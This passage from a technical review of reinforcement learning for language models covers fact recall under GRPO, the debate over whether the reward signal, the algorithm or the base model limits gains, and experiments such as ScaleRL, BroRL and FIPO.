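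A model can learn a fact that no text contains if its reward comes from a laboratory measurement, such as whether a compound binds to a protein. It still needs enough trials to find that fact, though its knowledge of chemistry can reduce the number by narrowing the choice of compounds.

### Recalling facts the model already had

Pre-trained models seldom face 100,000 equally likely answers, because they have usually read something relevant. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) studied what reward does when a model has already read something relevant. In *Beyond Reasoning*, they trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions from memory. The models had to give a short answer without writing out their reasoning, and GRPO rewarded them only for being right. A larger language model compared each answer with the answer key.

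The researchers removed every test question that asked for the same fact as a training question. They found candidate pairs by textual similarity, then asked a language model whether the two questions had the same subject and asked the same thing about it. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, this reduced the test set from 3,610 questions to 3,300. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the three models.

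| Test | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | Rejection fine-tuning | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 55.9 | 57.3 | 59.5 | 65.2 |
| Natural Questions | 24.8 | 26.2 | 29.7 | 39.1 |
| PopQA | 20.5 | 25.8 | 24.9 | 27.1 |
| SimpleQA | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.3 |

The average relative gain over all twelve combinations of model and test is 27%, or 36% without SimpleQA, whose questions are especially hard. GRPO's advantage over supervised fine-tuning varies widely. Fine-tuning on the correct answers achieved about a tenth of GRPO's gain on Natural Questions but four fifths of it on PopQA.

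#### Questions that 128 attempts never answered

Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question before training. On Natural Questions test questions that a model initially got wrong, GRPO was much more likely to correct the answer if the right one had appeared often in those samples. It corrected about 52% of the answers when the right one had appeared 9 to 16 times and about 84% when it had appeared at least 65 times. GRPO still corrected 6–13% when the right answer had never appeared.

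They also divided the training questions in the same way and trained separate models on three groups of equal size.

| Correct answers among 128 samples before training | Share of the full gain that training on this group alone achieved |
|---|---|
| 0 | 83% |
| 3 to 64 | 70% |
| 65 or more | 31% |

Questions with no correct answer made up only about 18% of the full training data, yet they were the most useful group. According to the paper's abstract, they "drive" about 83% of the gain. The percentages for the three groups come from separate training runs and add up to 184%, so the 83% figure doesn't mean that the other questions contributed only 17%. The models evidently learned much of the same thing from each group.

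If a model has a 1% chance of giving the right answer on each attempt, it will miss it in all 128 attempts 28% of the time. GRPO went through the training questions eight times, with five rollouts per question each time, so it made 40 attempts at each question. The chance that at least one of the 40 succeeds is about a third if the right answer has a probability of 1%, and 0.04% if it has a probability of one in 100,000. Rewards on these questions started near zero and rose steadily, as one would expect if training found the more probable of these right answers and reinforced them.

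#### Why the study speaks of unlocking

Yang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning helps a model recall facts it already holds and doesn't add new ones. Their best evidence is that the test facts were separate from the training facts. The verifier never scored an answer to a test question during training, so the rewards contained no direct information about the test facts. A model that then names the right person or place must have already had the information or guessed.

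Repeated sampling supports this explanation. After training, the models did as well on Natural Questions with one or two attempts as they had with 16 or 32 before, but the gap between the trained and original models narrowed considerably as the number of attempts approached 256. The original models could usually produce the facts if given enough attempts.

However, the training did more than make each model's most frequent answer more common. Taking the most frequent of 32 answers from an original model barely improved accuracy. GRPO must therefore have made some correct answers overtake wrong ones that had been more common, even on questions not used in training. The study doesn't identify what changed inside the models.

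Better guessing could explain some of the gain. A model might learn which kinds of answer the questions usually call for, or how precise an answer has to be, without recalling anything it couldn't recall before. Except with SimpleQA, the gains carried over from one set of questions to another, so habits specific to one test can't explain all of them. General guessing habits could carry over too, but they would help little with questions that have thousands of plausible answers.

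Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, trained gpt-oss-20b on TriviaQA and let it reason before answering. The share of answers that matched the key exactly rose from 36.5% to 63.6%. When another model first extracted the answer from the response, the score rose only from 60.1% to 70.0%, so most of the apparent gain under exact matching came from how the model presented its answers. On Natural Questions, which the model hadn't trained on, the score with extraction rose from 30.7% to 34.9%. The trained model's reasoning was slightly longer but didn't look consistently better, and the right answer often came up earlier.

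Neither study found much improvement on SimpleQA. Yang and colleagues attribute this partly to rare rewards, since the models answered only about 4% of the questions correctly before training. But training worked well on the questions with no correct answers in 128 samples, where rewards were even rarer at the start. More likely, models of this size never stored most of the facts needed to answer SimpleQA questions, so training had little knowledge to make easier to recall.

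A developer has to put such facts into the model by other means, and reinforcement learning can then help the model find them. *RING* (2026), a method for adding large amounts of knowledge to a model, has a reinforcement learning stage that trains the model to write out the relevant stored passage before it answers. The reward gives partial credit for how much of the passage's title and content the model reproduces, which the verifier can check only because it has the correct passage.

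## Is the algorithm or the reward signal the limit?

A factor limits a training run if improving it alone would improve the result. Several factors can limit a run at once, and one that limits it early may stop doing so later. Which factors limit a run also depends on the result being measured, since a change can raise average accuracy without helping the model solve any new problems.

Researchers disagree about whether the reward signal, the algorithm or the base model usually limits what reinforcement learning can add. The signal consists of the training problems and everything the environment returns about an attempt, including any errors in the score. The algorithm determines which responses the trainer samples and how their scores change the model's parameters.

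### Three positions

The argument that the reward signal is the limit starts from the fact that a model can't learn a distinction that its feedback doesn't reflect. If a verifier returns one bit per rollout, no update rule can extract more than one bit from that feedback. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued for learning from richer experience in a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. Yue and colleagues connect the essay with agents that interact with an environment over many turns and learn from what happens, instead of submitting a single answer to be graded.

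Companies that build such environments, including Mechanize and Scale AI, also take this side. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Scale AI's head of product for agents put reinforcement learning at more than half of the company's training work, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. He also thought that models generalize only to a limited extent beyond the tasks they practise, which would mean that each new kind of task needs its own environment. Both companies profit if environments are the bottleneck, and strong demand for environments doesn't rule out a better algorithm that would need fewer of them.

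Others blame the algorithm. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has criticized spreading one final score over a whole rollout. Suppose that only 10 of a rollout's 1,000 tokens affect the outcome, and that every token adds the same amount of independent noise to the update. An algorithm that used only those 10 tokens would cut the variance of the update by a factor of 100, so it would need about a hundredth as many rollouts for an equally precise update. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) attributes some apparent limits of reinforcement learning to insufficient exploration, because trainers sample too few rollouts per prompt.

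Yue and colleagues make the main argument that the base model is the limit. Pre-training makes sensible responses likely enough to earn rewards, but it also confines the search. Most responses that differ greatly from the base model's usual output are nonsense and fail, so training makes them even less likely. On this view, a better starting model helps more than better training of the same one. But Yue and colleagues don't rule out the other explanations, and they suggest that better exploration and multi-turn interaction might overcome the limit.

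### Six algorithms with the same reward

Yue and colleagues tested the effect of the algorithm by training Qwen2.5-7B with six different ones, using the same 2,000 Omni-MATH problems and the same right-or-wrong reward. The algorithms differ mainly in how they calculate the advantage. For example, PPO trains a second network to predict the reward, while RLOO compares each rollout with the average of the others in its group. The researchers compared each trained model's pass@1 with the base model's pass@256. The gap shows how far the trained model is from solving on its first attempt every problem that the base model solves at least once in 256 attempts. The table gives percentages for the 821 test problems, with the gaps in percentage points.

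| Algorithm | pass@1 | pass@256 | Gap to the base model's pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 58.9 |
| ReMax | 23.8 | 67.5 | 45.3 |
| GRPO | 25.1 | 68.3 | 44.0 |
| DAPO | 26.5 | 67.0 | 42.6 |
| PPO | 26.8 | 69.2 | 42.3 |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0 | 69.7 | 41.1 |
| RLOO | 28.1 | 69.2 | 41.0 |

The best and worst algorithms differ by 4.3 points, while every algorithm leaves a gap of more than 40 points. ReMax may have done worst because its baseline is the reward of the model's single most likely response. That baseline is always 0 or 1, which makes the updates noisy. DAPO scored in the middle but needed three to six times as many samples per batch, because it replaces groups of responses that are all correct or all wrong.

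The small differences suggest that the choice among these six algorithms didn't limit the results. But all six sample directly from the current policy and give every token in a rollout much the same credit, although PPO can vary it. If a shared weakness limited all six, the differences between them could be just as small, so the algorithm could still be the limit.

The comparison also seems to come from early in training, since GRPO's scores match its 150-step checkpoint. By step 450, GRPO's gap had narrowed from 41.1 points to 24.7 on the training problems, but only from 44.0 to 40.8 on the test problems. Much of the remaining gap on the test problems may therefore be because the model learned little from the 2,000 training problems that applied to others, which would make the data the limit.

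Two further changes affected coverage more than accuracy. Sampling 32 rollouts per prompt instead of 8 raised pass@128, although that run was shorter. The base model still overtook the trained model when enough answers were sampled in evaluation. Adding a penalty to keep the policy close to the base model left pass@1 about the same but, surprisingly, lowered pass@128 considerably.

### Ceilings and speed

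Comparing algorithms at a single point can't distinguish one that learns slowly from one that will stop improving too soon. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to separate the two. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, tested it every 100 steps on 1,000 held-out problems from the same collection, and fitted a curve to its average success rate R after C GPU-hours:

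R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R₀ is the starting success rate and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches as training continues. C_mid is the amount of compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point. A change to the algorithm can raise A, or change B and C_mid so that the model approaches the same ceiling sooner.

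Khatri and colleagues first made changes one at a time to a version of GRPO, and two of them raised the ceiling substantially. One replaced DAPO's loss function, which ignores a token once its probability has moved too far in the direction of the update, with CISPO, which keeps every token and caps only its weight. The other addressed a rounding problem. The program that generates the rollouts and the one that computes the updates calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. Using 32-bit numbers in the model's final layer reduced this mismatch and raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, so part of the apparent limit on reinforcement learning was due to numerical error.

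They then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and removed them one at a time, spending 16,000 GPU-hours on each run. This time, every version reached about the same ceiling, within the 0.02 error margin estimated from three identical runs. The changes mostly affected speed. Going back to DAPO's loss, for instance, lowered the efficiency exponent from 2.01 to 1.77.

The two sets of results are consistent because numerical precision was a binding constraint in the original setup but stopped being one once the rest of the recipe had made training stable. It could still bind elsewhere, since the precision fix helped again when the researchers applied ScaleRL to a larger model. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) adapts the curve to a general scheme in which data, verifier quality and coverage can move the ceiling, while loss design, sampling and precision more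 directly affect efficiency. The experiments that removed one component at a time fit this scheme, but those that added one at a time contradict it. The boundary isn't firm even within Khatri and colleagues' paper. Its abstract lists the order of training problems among the choices that mainly affect speed, but in one experiment, dropping problems the model had mastered raised the ceiling.

Other changes moved the ceiling even with the full recipe in place:

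| ScaleRL run | Ceiling A | Half of the gain reached after (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: 8B model, 16 rollouts per prompt | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| 8 rollouts per prompt, same total batch | 0.585 | 2,542 |
| 32 rollouts per prompt, same total batch | 0.595 | 2,936 |
| Batch size of 2,048 instead of 768 | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Responses of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| Larger model, Llama-4 Scout | 0.710 | 4,242 |

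According to the fitted curves, the standard run has made 70% of its eventual gain after 4,000 GPU-hours, while the run with longer responses has made only 12%. A researcher who stopped there would pick the standard run, even though its ceiling is lower.

The larger model improved the most, and it passed the smaller model's final performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, calls model scale the most impactful of the options. This is good evidence for the base-model position, but it doesn't separate the effects of a larger network's capacity from those of the additional knowledge it gained in pre-training.

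"Ceiling" here means A, the limit of average accuracy on problems like those in training, which is narrower than its meaning in the dispute about new abilities. Sharpening alone can raise A, and Khatri and colleagues didn't compare it with the base model's pass@k. They also chose a formula in which progress must level off. When they fitted curves to the first half of their longest run, a power law predicted an eventual success rate of 100%, while the sigmoid predicted 64.5% and closely matched the second half. The sigmoid therefore describes this training well up to 100,000 GPU-hours, but a later jump like the one in Sun and colleagues' Manufactoria experiment remains possible.

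### More rollouts after a plateau

After their ProRL model stopped improving at 3,000 steps, Liu and colleagues tested whether broader exploration would improve it further. Their method, BroRL, samples 512 rollouts per prompt instead of 16. They trained one copy of the model with each method on the same hardware and scored both on mathematics, code and the Reasoning Gym puzzles.

| Training after the plateau | Hours | Rollouts (millions) | Mathematics | Code | Reasoning Gym |
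|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 rollouts per prompt | 133.8 | 10.4 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 rollouts per prompt | 122.8 | 14.1 | 62.85 | 53.48 | 62.82 |
| 512 rollouts per prompt | 173.8 | 20.0 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

After slightly less training time, the version with 512 rollouts led by 0.8 points in mathematics, 0.7 in code and 1.4 on the puzzles. In a separate comparison on more than 10,000 problems at equal computation, its pass@1 averaged a third of a percentage point higher. With so many problems, even this small difference is very unlikely to be chance variation in the test, but it comes from one pair of training runs.

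The theory behind BroRL concerns correct answers that a group of rollouts misses. Raising the probability of one response lowers the combined probability of the others, so an update can make unsampled correct responses less likely. Liu and colleagues analyze a single update to a policy that chooses one token. The sampled tokens always increase the total probability of correct answers, whereas the unsampled tokens can increase or decrease it. The expected size of each token's part in the unsampled contribution depends on p²(1 − p)^N, where p is the token's probability and N is the number of rollouts.

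A correct response with a probability of 1% is missing from 85% of groups of 16 rollouts, but from only 0.6% of groups of 512. At a probability of 0.1%, the shares are 98% and 60%. At one in a million, it is almost always missing from groups of either size. Larger groups therefore protect and reinforce moderately rare solutions, but they almost never include the rarest ones. On some benchmarks, neither version improved consistently, and Liu and colleagues suggest that 512 rollouts may still be too few for some of the harder problems.

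The larger number of rollouts per prompt may not have caused BroRL's gains. BroRL raised rollouts per prompt from 16 to 512 and cut prompts per step from 512 to 128, so each step's batch grew from 8,192 rollouts to 65,536. Khatri and colleagues found that larger batches raise the performance ceiling, while changing the number of rollouts per prompt within a fixed batch made little difference. They tried only 8 to 32 rollouts per prompt, so their result doesn't contradict BroRL's. A run with 4,096 prompts and 16 rollouts each would show whether BroRL's gains came from the larger batch.

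BroRL also collected about 35% more rollouts in slightly less time, because graphics processors are more efficient when they generate many responses to one prompt. A larger share of those rollouts was useful, with 62% remaining after the trainer discarded groups that were all correct or all wrong, compared with 41% for groups of 16. The method therefore changes the amount of feedback as well as how the trainer explores.

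### When a policy stops trying alternatives

Exploration can also shrink during training, as the entropy of the policy's token probabilities often falls sharply. *R^3* (2026) cites work by Cui and colleagues (2025) in which entropy collapsed early and performance then levelled off too soon.

Suppose a policy chooses between two approaches to a problem with probabilities of 60% and 40%, an entropy of 0.97 bits. A group of eight rollouts almost always includes the less common approach. If training shifts the probabilities to 99% and 1%, entropy falls to 0.08 bits and only 8% of groups include it. If only that approach works on harder problems, few groups will contain a success to reinforce.

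According to *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), entropy collapse comes mainly from tokens with positive advantages. This makes sense, because successful rollouts consist mostly of tokens that were already likely, and rewarding them makes them even more likely. The study controlled entropy by changing the weight of positive-advantage tokens in the update.

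Simpler remedies have worked less well. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites evidence that sampling at a higher temperature postpones the collapse but doesn't prevent it. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025), adding an entropy bonus to the training objective made entropy explode and the policy unstable, presumably because the bonus favours randomness even when it doesn't help solve the problem. That paper attributes the collapse partly to the algorithm, which treats all tokens alike, and partly to a poor ordering of the training problems, which is part of the signal.

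Researchers still disagree about how much entropy matters. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that runs with lower entropy throughout training ended with worse performance, while differences confined to the last steps hardly mattered. This fits the idea that early exploration determines what a model learns. But Khatri and colleagues compared two batch sizes whose entropy followed nearly identical paths, and the larger batch did much better on other tests. *Revisiting Entropy* also found that entropy's relation to performance depends heavily on the task. Low entropy suggests that a policy has stopped exploring, but raising it doesn't guarantee that the policy will explore anything useful. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* also gives another example of a numerical problem that held training back. Numerical fixes alone brought its model to 79% on the normal tests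 and 71% on the harder tests of AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks in simulated apps.

#### Rewarding a group for one success

A trainer can also encourage variety by changing the reward. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) uses pass@k itself as the reward. A group of k rollouts succeeds if at least one of them is correct, so a failed attempt at an unusual approach is penalized little when another rollout succeeds. The paper reports that this improved exploration, which in turn improved the model's ability to exploit what it had found.

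In a simplified policy with one logit for success, the slope of the ordinary objective is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. The slope of the pass@k objective is kp(1 − p)^k. With k = 8, the pass@k slope is about 7.5 times as steep on a problem the policy solves 1% of the time, and one sixteenth as steep on a problem it solves half the time. Training on pass@k therefore concentrates on harder problems, and its slope is steepest at a success rate of about 11% instead of 50%. Both slopes are zero when the success rate is zero.

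The paper also describes its method as implicit reward design, which shows how hard it is to separate the reward signal from the algorithm. The verifier still gives each rollout the same verdict, so the trainer has no new information about which answers are right, but the new objective changes how much each success counts.

### Dividing the credit differently

Karpathy's criticism suggests a further test, keeping the final reward but changing how much of it each token receives. *FIPO* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, does this by multiplying each token's advantage by a weight that depends on how the policy has changed for the tokens that follow it.

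For each token in a rollout, the trainer takes the token's log-probability under the current policy and subtracts its log-probability under the policy that wrote the rollout. It sums these differences from that token onward, halving their weight every 32 positions. It then takes the exponential of the sum, limits it to between 1 and 1.2, and multiplies the token's advantage by the result. If the sum is 0.1, the weight is e^0.1 = 1.11 and an advantage of 1.73 becomes 1.91. If the sum is negative, the weight stays at 1. A token therefore counts for up to 20% more when training has been making the text from that point on more likely. In failed rollouts, the same weight increases the penalty.

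Computing the importance weights requires no second model and no further scoring by the verifier. Training uses each batch of rollouts for eight updates. Before the first update, the current policy is the one that generated the rollouts, so every weight is 1. After that, the weights reflect how earlier updates changed the policy, and those changes depend only on the final rewards.

Ma and colleagues compared FIPO with DAPO on Qwen2.5-32B, using the same training problems and reward. The table gives percentages, and each test has 30 problems.

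| Measure | AIME 2024, DAPO | AIME 2024, FIPO | AIME 2025, DAPO | AIME 2025, FIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 50 | 56 | 38 | 43 |
| Majority vote of 32 | 60 | 73 | 47 | 50 |
| pass@32 | 80 | 83 | 63 | 67 |

Average response length levelled off at about 4,000 tokens with DAPO but grew to more than 10,000 with FIPO. According to The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen team makes AI models think deeper with new algorithm*, the DAPO-trained model usually stopped at its first answer, while the FIPO-trained model used the extra tokens to check it, sometimes with a different method.

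Better credit assignment thus seems to have made the model more reliable, but the gain in pass@32 amounts to one additional problem on each test. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that expanding the range of problems a model can solve remains difficult, and that without outside knowledge or tools, reinforcement learning mainly refines how a model uses what it already knows. The comparison is also less even because FIPO's model used about two and a half times as many tokens per attempt.

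The weights may not have caused the whole gain. FIPO also used mini-batches twice as large as DAPO's standard ones because they made training more stable. Without a filter for tokens whose probabilities had changed too much, training collapsed at around step 70. Running DAPO with the larger mini-batches, and FIPO with its weights shuffled among the tokens, would show how much the placement of credit contributed.

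*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) derives token-level credit from a similar sum. It compares the policy with a fixed reference model and lowers a token's advantage when the rest of the rollout is more probable under the policy than under the reference. FIPO instead strengthens a token's update when later tokens have become more probable than at the start of the batch. Both methods vary credit across tokens without any new reward, but they can differ in which tokens receive more.

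### Changing the signal under the same algorithm

Changes to the reward signal have had both larger and smaller effects than these. In the Manufactoria experiment, adding partial credit allowed a model that had made no progress to solve the entire test set. Token-by-token checks had a similar effect on the hardest prompts in Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's artificial task. On MATH-500, however, even random rewards produced most of the gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

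These results can't establish that the signal generally matters more than the algorithm, because researchers chose the tasks to demonstrate particular effects. Manufactoria and the artificial task included problems that the starting model almost never solved, so a finer score could help a great deal. On MATH-500, the model already had most of the ability being tested and needed little information from the reward to show it. The algorithm comparisons used problems between these extremes, which the model solved often enough to learn from but not reliably.

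### Which factor binds at which success rate

If every rollout fails and the verifier gives no other information, a new update rule can't help. FIPO only rescales advantages, which are all zero in this case, and under pass@k training the group's reward is zero as well. An algorithm with a different baseline could still make the failed responses less likely, but it would have no evidence about which untried responses to favour.

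Broader exploration is a partial exception, because it can find a few successes on a prompt that previously had none. As with BroRL, this works only for moderately rare solutions.

Once some rollouts succeed, exploration and credit assignment determine how much the model learns from them. The experiments support this more strongly for accuracy than for coverage. Fixing a rounding error raised an accuracy ceiling by nine percentage points, and FIPO raised pass@1 by five or six. But within 32 attempts, FIPO solved just one more problem per test, all six algorithms tested by Yue and colleagues left pass@256 close to the base model's, and BroRL's published comparison covers average scores rather than coverage. So far, better algorithms have mostly helped models learn from solutions they could already sample.

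The algorithm and the signal are also easy to confuse. FIPO can only redistribute what the final scores already imply, but its token-level advantages look like the output of a process reward. Ma and colleagues describe it as turning a sparse reward into dense supervision of every token. By contrast, a verifier that checks each step can detect an error at step 12 even if no rollout has ever succeeded. The improvement is in the algorithm if a program could compute the token weights from the policy, the rollouts and their final scores alone. If the weights also require a test result, an error message or another model's judgment, the signal has improved.

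### An experiment that would separate the factors

Most of these studies change one factor and hold the others at a single setting, so their answers depend on that setting. The invented success rates below illustrate how much the answers can change.

| | Ordinary GRPO | Better exploration and credit assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for fully correct answers only | 0% | 0% |
| Partial credit | 40% | 60% |

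The new algorithm adds 20 points with partial credit but nothing with the strict reward, so two researchers could measure its effect correctly and still disagree about whether it matters. Switching from the strict reward to partial credit adds 40 points with the old algorithm and 60 with the new one, so no single number describes the importance of either factor.

A factorial experiment avoids this problem by testing every combination of signal, algorithm and base model, which makes eight combinations if there are two of each. The base models could be the same network with and without mid-training on relevant problems, so that they wouldn't differ in size. Every run would need the same number of generated tokens and verifier calls, since otherwise a method like BroRL could gain just by collecting more scores. Each combination would also need its own tuning, because a poor setting could make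 a good algorithm look limited. Khatri and colleagues found, for example, that DAPO's performance ceiling depends on its clipping limit.

The test problems should span several levels of difficulty for the base model, such as problems it solves in one of 10 attempts, one of 1,000, and none of 10,000. Researchers would then measure pass@1 and pass@k at large k separately for each level. If the account above is right, the algorithm should matter most on the easiest of these problems. It should have almost no effect on the hardest unless the reward signal or the base model also improves, or learning carries over from easier problems.

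Three repetitions of each combination would require 24 runs. Khatri and colleagues' runs with one component removed took 16,000 GPU-hours each. At that rate, the experiment would take 384,000 GPU-hours, nearly as much as their whole study. Khatri and colleagues left structured and dense rewards to future work. Using smaller models on artificial tasks would take far less compute, and if the pre-training data were known, researchers could also check which solutions were new.
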